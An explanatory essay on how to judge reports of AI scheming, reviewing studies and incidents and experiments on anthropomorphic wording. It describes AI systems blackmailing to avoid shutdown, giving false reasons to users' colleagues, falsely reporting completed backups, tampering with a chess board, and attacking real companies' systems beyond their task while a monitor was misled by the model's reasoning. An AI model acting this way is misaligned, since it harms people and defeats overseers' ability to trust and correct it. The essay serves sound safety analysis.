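Most people learn about dangerous AI behaviour from reports on systems they have never used. These reports often say that a model "schemed", "lied" or "believed" it was in a test. Someone who thinks of models as agents may take these words as proof of a motive, while someone who thinks of them as statistical systems may dismiss the whole report because of them. Safety researchers disagree about when the words are justified.

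### The dispute over mental terms

An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers noted impressive feats like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted entirely of requests for an orange.

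Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Much of it relies on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. Other studies lack a suitable control. In a study of "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, so the models' wrong answers may show only that they follow instructions.

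Summerfield and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely say what would count as scheming, and rely on frightening cover stories instead. If researchers tell a model to reach its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of a wish to survive. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months.

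Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related criticism but distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic use. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and getting it requires changing the suspected cause and ruling out others. Readers take a word like "deception" as a claim about causes even when the experiment measured only behaviour. For example, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction in their prompt to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation until other researchers traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

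Society can't always wait for causal evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or further investigation, and that the standard of evidence should depend on how harmful a miss would be compared with a false alarm. They object only to describing uncertain evidence as settled. This seems right, since a regulator can act on a 20% risk without claiming that it is 90%.

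In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) argue that mental terms are justified because they help people predict what an agent will do, which was also Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance. In their simulated company, AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees. Two employees privately refused to work with Bob, a colleague who had harassed them. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private but no instructions to lie, and another agent kept pressing them for reasons. Of 140 agents built on models with public weights, 135 tried to avoid the pairing with Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons.

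Taraz and colleagues argue that an observer who attributes a goal to an agent halfway through a run can predict the rest of it far better than one who doesn't. They define deception by behaviour, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief, and make no claim about what goes on in the agent's mind.

One experiment shows how to test a claim about an agent's goal. An agent acting for an employee who objected to Bob could accept a colleague's request for a 4 p.m. meeting, then use it as an excuse to miss a meeting with Bob. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of 10 runs. In a control version, where the employee had no objection to Bob, the agent usually offered to move the colleague's meeting. The excuse therefore depended on the aim of avoiding Bob. Knowing that the agent predicts text would not have led anyone to expect this.

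This control is the sort of evidence that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. "It wanted to avoid Bob" is a useful summary if it predicts what the agent does when it no longer has a reason to avoid him. It does not establish a general habit of lying, since 11 of the 20 agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in the main experiment.

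### Why a model's beliefs are hard to establish

A false statement can have different causes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates this with animals. A stick insect fools predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. One way to tell the dog from the poker player is to make the audience sceptical. A dog that keeps whining after its owner has stopped believing it is probably following a habit.

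This test is harder to run on language models. People usually infer someone's beliefs from her actions and desires. Biologists can guess what an animal wants, which is generally food, safety, a fight or a mate, but nobody has a comparable list for language models. Since a model's beliefs and desires are both unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

Changing a model's situation to test one of its beliefs may also change that belief. When researchers wrote a prompt telling Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying. Another prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent who had to conceal a security breach from the president. Gemini assured him that all was well, but it also described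 its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. In scenarios of this kind, it almost always dropped the character once researchers told it it could stop role-playing. Counting both replies as lies would treat a possible mistake and a piece of fiction as the same behaviour.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it can be incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question, and the models often switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. An agent's actions can be better evidence than its written reasoning. If the manager's chatbot read an error message from the backup program and then reported success, its report contradicted information it had, whatever reasoning it wrote in between.

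### Six questions about a report

A reader can learn a good deal about the danger without first deciding whether the system has beliefs or goals. She can ask:

1. What did the system do? Commands, messages and changed files are better evidence than a phrase like "tried to escape". Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of cheating at chess whose definition of a hack included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. It might also have played badly. However, one model, OpenAI's o3, did try to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

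2. What had people told it? The answer should include hidden instructions, any role the model had to play, and whether a person suggested the harmful step.

3. Does the behaviour persist when prompts and incentives change? Researchers should repeat the test many times, with neutral wording and without the supposed motive. They should also vary how they score it. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of answers using different AI graders and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

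4. What simpler explanation fits? Common candidates are an ambiguous instruction, role-play and a trained habit of finishing tasks. A simpler explanation isn't necessarily a reassuring one, because a habit of finishing tasks can do a lot of damage.

5. What could the system reach? A model that can only write text to a researcher is in a different position from one with a company's passwords.

6. What harm follows whether or not it "meant" it? In the experiments on blame, people cared mainly about who had chosen the harmful act, but a deleted database is gone whoever chose to delete it.

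A report that answers only the first question may be worth investigating, but it can't show how likely the behaviour is to happen again.

### Anthropic's blackmail simulation

In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude models and other companies' models in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an AI assistant learned from emails that an employee was having an affair, and it sometimes threatened to expose him unless he dropped a plan to shut it down. The employee was fictional, so the threats harmed no one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) confirms that models from across the industry sometimes behaved this way.

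The researchers had made blackmail hard to avoid. They said they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer more options (Fortune, 2025). Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Willison (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's alignment researchers, who later said that the point was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. That purpose doesn't make the result false, but a scenario designed to produce a vivid example can't show how often an assistant would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

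The model may well have merely completed a story set up to end in blackmail, as the statistics picture alone implies. The result is still a reason for concern, because if an assistant with a real email account completes the same story, a real person receives the threat. But the simulation doesn't show that the model is afraid of being shut down and will do anything to survive, as the agent picture alone implies. A model that was playing a part, or pursuing its assigned goal by the only means left, could have written the same email.

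Later results don't fit either reading well. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on this test, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic achieved this by training the models on stories in which fictional AIs in similar predicaments behave well and explain why. Evidently, training could change the tendency, so it was neither a fixed drive nor a necessary result of predicting text. But a model that has learned from stories resembling the test may do better on the test than in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

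In 2025, an employer could reasonably have concluded that the simulation was good evidence that assistants could blackmail people, though weak evidence about how often they do. That possibility would have been reason enough to have a person approve an assistant's emails.

### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of information by attacking a target in a fictional scenario. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. None of them specified which systems it was allowed to attack.

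In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages. One system leaked its access details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that its target was a real company. The model assumed the company was part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name, then downloaded user data and deleted records.

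When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, since the models' reasoning regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. It had rerun parts of the incidents with changes to what the model saw. These are some of the results for Mythos 5:

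| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| More signs that the internet was real | The reasoning said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the model went outside the test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
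| A reminder, immediately before its next step, to attack only the systems named in the task | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |

The model kept acting the same way when it saw signs that the internet was real, although what it wrote changed. Those signs should have made it more cautious if an honest belief in the simulation had been the whole explanation. The model was able to recognise such signs. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 looked at one result at a time, they classed 79% of the results as coming from real systems, whereas the original reasoning had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task.

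The evidence for recklessness is stronger than the evidence about the model's beliefs. Using tools that interpret a model's internal activity, Anthropic also found signs of unstated doubts about the simulation, but it considers the results inconclusive. The reruns started partway through an attack, so the model may have continued partly because it had already begun. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

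Both the configuration error and the model's behaviour needed fixing. Someone with only the statistics picture might see only the error, reasoning that a text predictor had continued a script labelled "simulation". Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but the model would still ignore warning signs. In a later simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The configuration error also can't explain a separate incident, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

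Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide the evidence, though someone with only the agent picture might say that they had broken out to pursue plans of their own. In reruns of a third incident, researchers told an unreleased model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. It did so every time within four steps of discovering that its target had gone offline, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to escape. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said that the operators wouldn't read them and in 13% otherwise, which complicates the finding about concealment. Even so, a reader who looked only for secret ambitions could overlook the more practical problem that nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

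Viewing a model as an agent can also make the incidents look too innocent. Readers who assume that a model has beliefs may excuse the attack as an honest mistake if the model says it believes it is in a simulation, much as Anthropic's July report did. An automated monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript failed in the same way. It relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and raised no alarm.

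Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't usually ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. However, most of the transcript sources it lists are tests and training runs, so the search is only weak evidence about how the models behave for customers.

### Incidents outside laboratories

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) examines what happens among ordinary users, using 3.4 million posts made on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The posts mentioned AI along with words suggesting surprise or misbehaviour, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model filtered out most of the irrelevant posts, and another scored the remaining 183,420 on a nine-point scale. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored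 at least 5, meaning that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error.

The 698 incidents include both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction without hiding it. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring incident, an AI agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of a popular software library of prejudice after he rejected its code.

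Some of the incidents resemble the missing backup. A coding agent claimed to have saved some files and confirmed it when the user asked twice, but it had never written them to disk, and the user lost the data. In another case, a user asked an agent to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive holding years of photographs. The researchers describe this as a misunderstanding, and it did more damage than many of the apparent deceptions. Most of the harm they found was minor or easy to reverse.

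The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. Models may have become more likely to misbehave, but people may also have used agents more or become better at documenting what went wrong. Without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, nobody can turn these counts into a rate. Some screenshots may also be fake, although the researchers tried to exclude fakes.

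The collection is some evidence against the complaint that dangerous behaviour appears only in contrived experiments. It is less useful for explaining the behaviour, because a screenshot rarely contains everything the system was told, and outsiders can't rerun the conversation with a different prompt. But they can often see what the agent did, what it had access to and what the user lost.

### From evidence to a decision

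An invented example shows how much difference a rerun can make. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's AI agent has a stable harmful tendency, meaning that it takes harmful shortcuts in many situations without encouragement. She then reads a transcript in which it took such a shortcut, but the prompt had steered it towards one. She estimates that an agent with the tendency would do this 90% of the time and an agent without it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 1.5. She can update her estimate with the formula

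new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. Although the transcript may be alarming to read, it raises her estimate only from 10% to 14%.

She then removes the leading prompt and runs the test again, and the agent still takes the shortcut. If an agent with the tendency would do this 70% of the time and one without it 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 7, which raises the odds to about 1.17 and the probability to 54%. If the agent had behaved well, the ratio would have been 30/90, and the probability would have fallen to about 5%.

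The calculation is reliable only if the ratios are accurate. If both prompts contained the same ambiguous instruction, the second result should have a ratio lower than 7. If someone had picked the first transcript as the worst of a thousand, its ratio would be close to 1, because even a fairly safe agent might produce one bad transcript in a thousand. Either picture can also distort the result. Someone who is certain that a text predictor can't have harmful tendencies starts at zero, so no evidence can raise her estimate. Someone who sees a motive in every odd sentence may give the first transcript a ratio of 7 and reach 44% before anyone has run a second test.

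Even a good estimate doesn't settle what to do. Suppose that restricting the agent would cost the company $5,000 a year and remove the risk, and that an agent with the tendency has a 10% chance of causing a serious loss each year. The expected loss is the probability of the tendency, times 10%, times the size of the loss:

| What the agent does | Possible loss | Expected loss at 14% | Expected loss at 54% |
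|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters that a person checks | $20,000 | $290 | $1,100 |
| Pays suppliers without supervision | $2 million | $29,000 | $108,000 |

The restriction costs more than it saves for the agent that drafts letters, even at 54%. It is worth the money for the agent that pays suppliers at 14%, and would have been worth it at 10%, the evaluator's estimate before reading anything.

These figures exclude ordinary mistakes. If an agent with no harmful tendency had a 1% chance each year of losing the same $2 million by mistake, that would add about $17,000 to the expected loss at 14%. The company would therefore have reason to limit the agent's payments even if the transcript was role-play.

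## Trying to correct the beliefs

Most people who read about an AI incident can't rerun the test or inspect the commands, so their judgment depends heavily on what they already believe about AI. To correct those beliefs, critics of human-like language would have writers stop saying that models "think" or "lie", so that fewer readers imagine an agent. Others would explain how language models work, or train the people who investigate and report incidents. Any of these remedies could fail to change people's beliefs, or could change them without making judgments more accurate.

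### Changing the words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had Americans with no training in computer science answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

Most participants read about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers prepared two versions of each set of texts, with the same facts in both. In the human-like version, they used verbs associated with people and made the AI the one that acts. In the plain version, they used more mechanical verbs or wrote that people use the AI to do something. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions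 they do", and the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish a remedy that does nothing from a study too small to detect its effect. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios like the ones an evaluator can use to update her estimate of danger:

Bayes factor = P(results if wording makes no difference) / P(results if wording makes a difference)

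If the factor is 7.1, the results are about seven times as probable if wording makes no difference. Someone who began with even odds should then be 88% confident that it makes none (7.1 / 8.1). With a factor of 1.9, she should be only 66% confident. Hou and colleagues count a factor above 3 as moderate evidence of no difference, and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. These are some of their results:

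| Opinion | Bayes factor, language model texts | Bayes factor, both technologies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| How responsible the developer or deployer is for harm | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| How responsible the AI itself is for harm | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Safety testing is effective | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| AI is good for society | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| AI will teach as well as human teachers | 0.6 | 1.8 |

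With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 measures. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on seven and was inconclusive on six, including fear of losing control, the measure closest to a judgment of danger.

The questions about control after the reading were harder to agree with than the ones before it, so agreement fell in every group. Among people who read about language models, it fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale with the human-like text and by 0.41 with the plain text. The gap of 0.12 points could be due to chance, but the *p*-value implies a Cohen's *d* of about 0.17, almost the same as the average effect of autonomy on perceived harm in the Corion experiments. For recommendation systems, agreement fell slightly more with the human-like text, which is why the combined result looks more clearly like no effect.

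A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed that a real difference would typically be around half a point on a five-point scale, about four times the gap they found. When they assumed effects half as large, only two of the 13 measures for language models still counted as evidence of no difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording but provides little evidence about a small one. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether language models have goals or intentions, so it's unclear whether the plain text failed to weaken the picture of models as agents or weakened it without affecting other opinions.

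A separate group of 97 people read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks, including Anthropic's account of its blackmail simulation. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37 in favour of a change. Reading alarming material once can evidently shift opinions. The warnings did not clearly change fear of losing control by the researchers' test, but that test did not account for the change in questions. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points in this group, less than in any other, which suggests that the warnings did make people more afraid.

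### Products, blame and job titles

Two years earlier, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, had tested whether wording affects trust. They showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two health apps, and randomly chose which one to describe in human terms. People picked the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, both when they chose for themselves and when they judged which would work better for users in general. The team included Emily Bender, lead author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, so this null result doesn't come from people who think such language is harmless.

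Personal assistants and drones were exceptions. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants, and in one of the two studies they preferred plain descriptions of drones when choosing for themselves. With so many comparisons, a few differences could arise by chance. The participants' comments suggest that they paid more attention to what was at stake. One participant, comparing two self-driving vehicles, trusted AI more with transporting goods than with transporting people.

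Grammar may affect blame more than trust, but the evidence is weak. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, only the less experienced students blamed "Dr. A.I." more when the wording presented it as an agent, and the overall averages for the two versions were almost identical (49.9 and 49.1 out of 100). The paper also concludes that this wording made students at every level of experience hold the company less responsible, but that reduction appears only in a statistical model that takes experience into account. The company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording, at 72 compared with 69. The study had 122 students, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

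An AI's job title may affect people's judgments more than the verbs used to describe it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee called Alex had. Overall, however, the label made no clear difference.

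Calling the AI an employee rather than a tool did affect managers whose companies already listed AI agents on organisation charts. Their accuracy in checking documents, which accounts for both overlooked errors and false flags, was about 0.37 out of 1 when the documents were attributed to an AI employee and 0.44 when the same documents were attributed to an AI tool. With the employee label, they also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI, and were more likely to ask for another review. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass), a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin describes a similar shift in responsibility: when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

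Wiles and colleagues' paper is a preliminary draft, and the affected group was small. If these managers made up 23% of the experiment, as they did of the wider survey, there were only about 60 of them for each label. Their companies also differ in other ways from companies that keep AI off the chart. But this is the only one of these wording experiments in which the researchers knew the right answers, so they could show that people's checking got worse, not just that it changed.

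### Explaining the machine

Changing only the verbs may not be enough to correct these beliefs. Before their survey, Chen and colleagues showed short videos that changed the whole explanation, following Dennett's three stances. The "machine" video explained the mechanism that produces text, the "tool" video explained what language models are useful for, and the "companion" video presented them as possible social partners with intentions. All three had the same introduction, narrator and short account of training.

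Only the companion video raised ratings of mental capacities, and it did so again nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people. The machine video did not lower the ratings compared with no video. There may have been little to correct, because most participants already gave low ratings for intentions and feelings.

The machine video did change other attitudes, in ways that should worry anyone who wants users to be more careful. People who watched it were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.70 among people who saw no video) and felt more positive about language models (4.98 compared with 4.48).

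In the second experiment, participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently of that, half contradicted themselves. One answer said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said diving there was banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

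This is some evidence that explaining the mechanism can make people more vigilant, but a contradiction is an easy warning sign to notice. When Theta's answers were consistent, people who had watched the machine video agreed with them 87% of the time, although half of those answers were false. The false report that the office manager's backup was complete was also consistent, so even if she had watched the machine video, she would have had no contradiction to notice, and she might have felt surer that she knew how to use the chatbot.

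Using a fallible system may correct some beliefs that a video has encouraged. People who had watched the companion video rated language models lower on capacities such as reasoning and knowledge if they answered questions with Theta before giving their ratings (5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated first). The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. Ratings of intentions and feelings did not clearly change, so people who see a system make mistakes may learn that it is less clever without learning anything about its goals.

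Developers could also make the products less human-like. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that human-like design made an AI seem more human but did not change how competent people judged it to be or whether they thought it shared their goals. If the reverse also holds, removing human-like features would make a chatbot seem less like a person without making anyone check its work more carefully.

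### Plainer official language

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues for plainer wording in laws and government contracts. It recommends verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank", and would reserve "decide" for people and institutions. It would replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor uses a face-matching program, who trained it, on what data, and how close a match it requires.

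Part of the argument is the psychological claim that human-like words lead people to treat AI systems as independent decision-makers and overlook the companies behind them. Hou and colleagues found that wording made no detectable difference to how people ranked the developer's responsibility, which counts against a large effect, at least from a single reading. The Dr. A.I. experiment gives the claim only weak support.

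The practical argument is stronger because it gives governments good reason to adopt precise wording whether or not it changes what anyone believes about AI. A law that names the company responsible for testing gives a regulator someone to hold to account. A contract that requires a system to "see an apple" is harder to enforce than one that specifies the type of image and the permitted error rate.

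People who follow the advice to describe AI with plainer verbs should be more careful about the beliefs that come with it. Brookings says that these systems have no intent, and calls it a misconception that they are beyond human control. Using plainer verbs doesn't require accepting either claim. A law based on the idea that AI never acts independently of the people who deploy it might leave out tests for behaviour that nobody configured, such as the attacks on real companies during Anthropic's security tests. The law could cover such behaviour in plain language by requiring the operator to test whether the system takes actions outside its assigned task.

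Supporters of plainer language can reply that one reading is a poor test of words that people see every day for years. The best evidence for this comes from conversations with AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. By the end, belief that AI is actually conscious was about 5 points out of 100 higher among people who had talked to the warm versions. In a separate study with only one conversation per person, the difference was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance.

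So repetition may change beliefs that a single session leaves alone. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, and they measured belief in consciousness rather than goals. A chatbot that says it enjoyed yesterday's talk also influences people much more than a verb in a news article does. To test whether repeated wording changes beliefs, researchers could send people a daily summary of AI news for several months, in either human-like or plain wording, then ask them to judge incidents whose danger the researchers already know.

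### Training evaluators and reporters

Freire and colleagues argue that education about AI should help people match their enthusiasm and concerns to evidence of what a system can reliably do. They also repeat Shanahan's advice to step back from a conversation now and then and recall how the system works. This would help someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend, but it could mislead someone who already believes that a text predictor is harmless. Training for evaluators and reporters should therefore make them consider both views of a chatbot, as a friend and as a harmless text predictor.

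Suppose a trainee receives the office manager's complaint about the missing backup. She would first write down an explanation from each picture: the chatbot produced a sentence that usually ends such exchanges, or it was trying to avoid the consequences of a failure. She would then list the evidence for each explanation and what further evidence would count against it. She might find that the false report is her only evidence of a motive so far. Then she would judge the behaviour. The chatbot twice reported a backup that didn't exist, and someone could lose important files, so it shouldn't run backups unsupervised. She would discuss motives only after that, if at all.

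A reporter could use the same exercise to choose a headline. "Chatbot lied to protect itself" attributes a motive to the chatbot, and "Experts say chatbot is just autocomplete" makes the problem sound trivial. "Chatbot twice reported a backup it never made" is true under either explanation and describes the problem readers need to worry about.

Writing down both explanations could also expose switching like the invoice salesman's, since a trainee who explains a failure as text prediction would have to ask whether she would explain a success the same way. But the exercise could become an empty routine in which trainees invent a weak alternative to the explanation they already prefer, or treat two explanations as equally likely when the evidence clearly favours one. Because earlier intuitions can survive later learning, trainees might also do well in the classroom and return to old habits before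 a deadline.

The experiments in this section tested wording, job titles, product design and short videos. None tested whether people judge incidents better after writing down both explanations, listing the evidence for each, or judging behaviour before naming motives. The closest support for any part of a course teaching these methods comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that people became less easily persuaded by an unreliable model when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. A course should therefore include cases with known answers, and trainees should learn after each one whether they missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

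A trial could randomly assign reviewers to the written exercise, a lecture on next-token prediction, or no training. All of them would then judge the same reports, some with plenty of time and some in a hurry, and do the same with new reports a few weeks later. Researchers would need the lecture group to tell whether the exercise adds anything to an ordinary explanation of how models work.

### The danger of correcting too much

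A course that merely persuaded people to stop seeing language models as agents could do harm. If it made the more suspicious reviewers in the invented example earlier judge like the other group, they would make fewer errors where danger was rare, so the course would look like a success. But they would miss about twice as many dangerous reports, which could do far more harm than the false alarms they avoided.

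Nobody has shown that explaining the mechanism has this effect on judgments of dangerous behaviour. The machine video made people more confident and more positive about language models, which is a reason to check for the effect, but it also made them more sceptical of contradictory answers.

The agent picture also helps people predict what a system will do next. Suppose a company discovers that its AI agent has been paying invoices without approval, and blocks its access to the payment program. A reviewer who thinks only about text prediction might consider the problem solved, but a colleague might ask what the agent would do if it were still trying to get the invoices paid, and so check whether it can reach an employee's saved password. She doesn't have to believe that the agent wants anything to ask this, but a course that taught her never to think in those terms might stop her.
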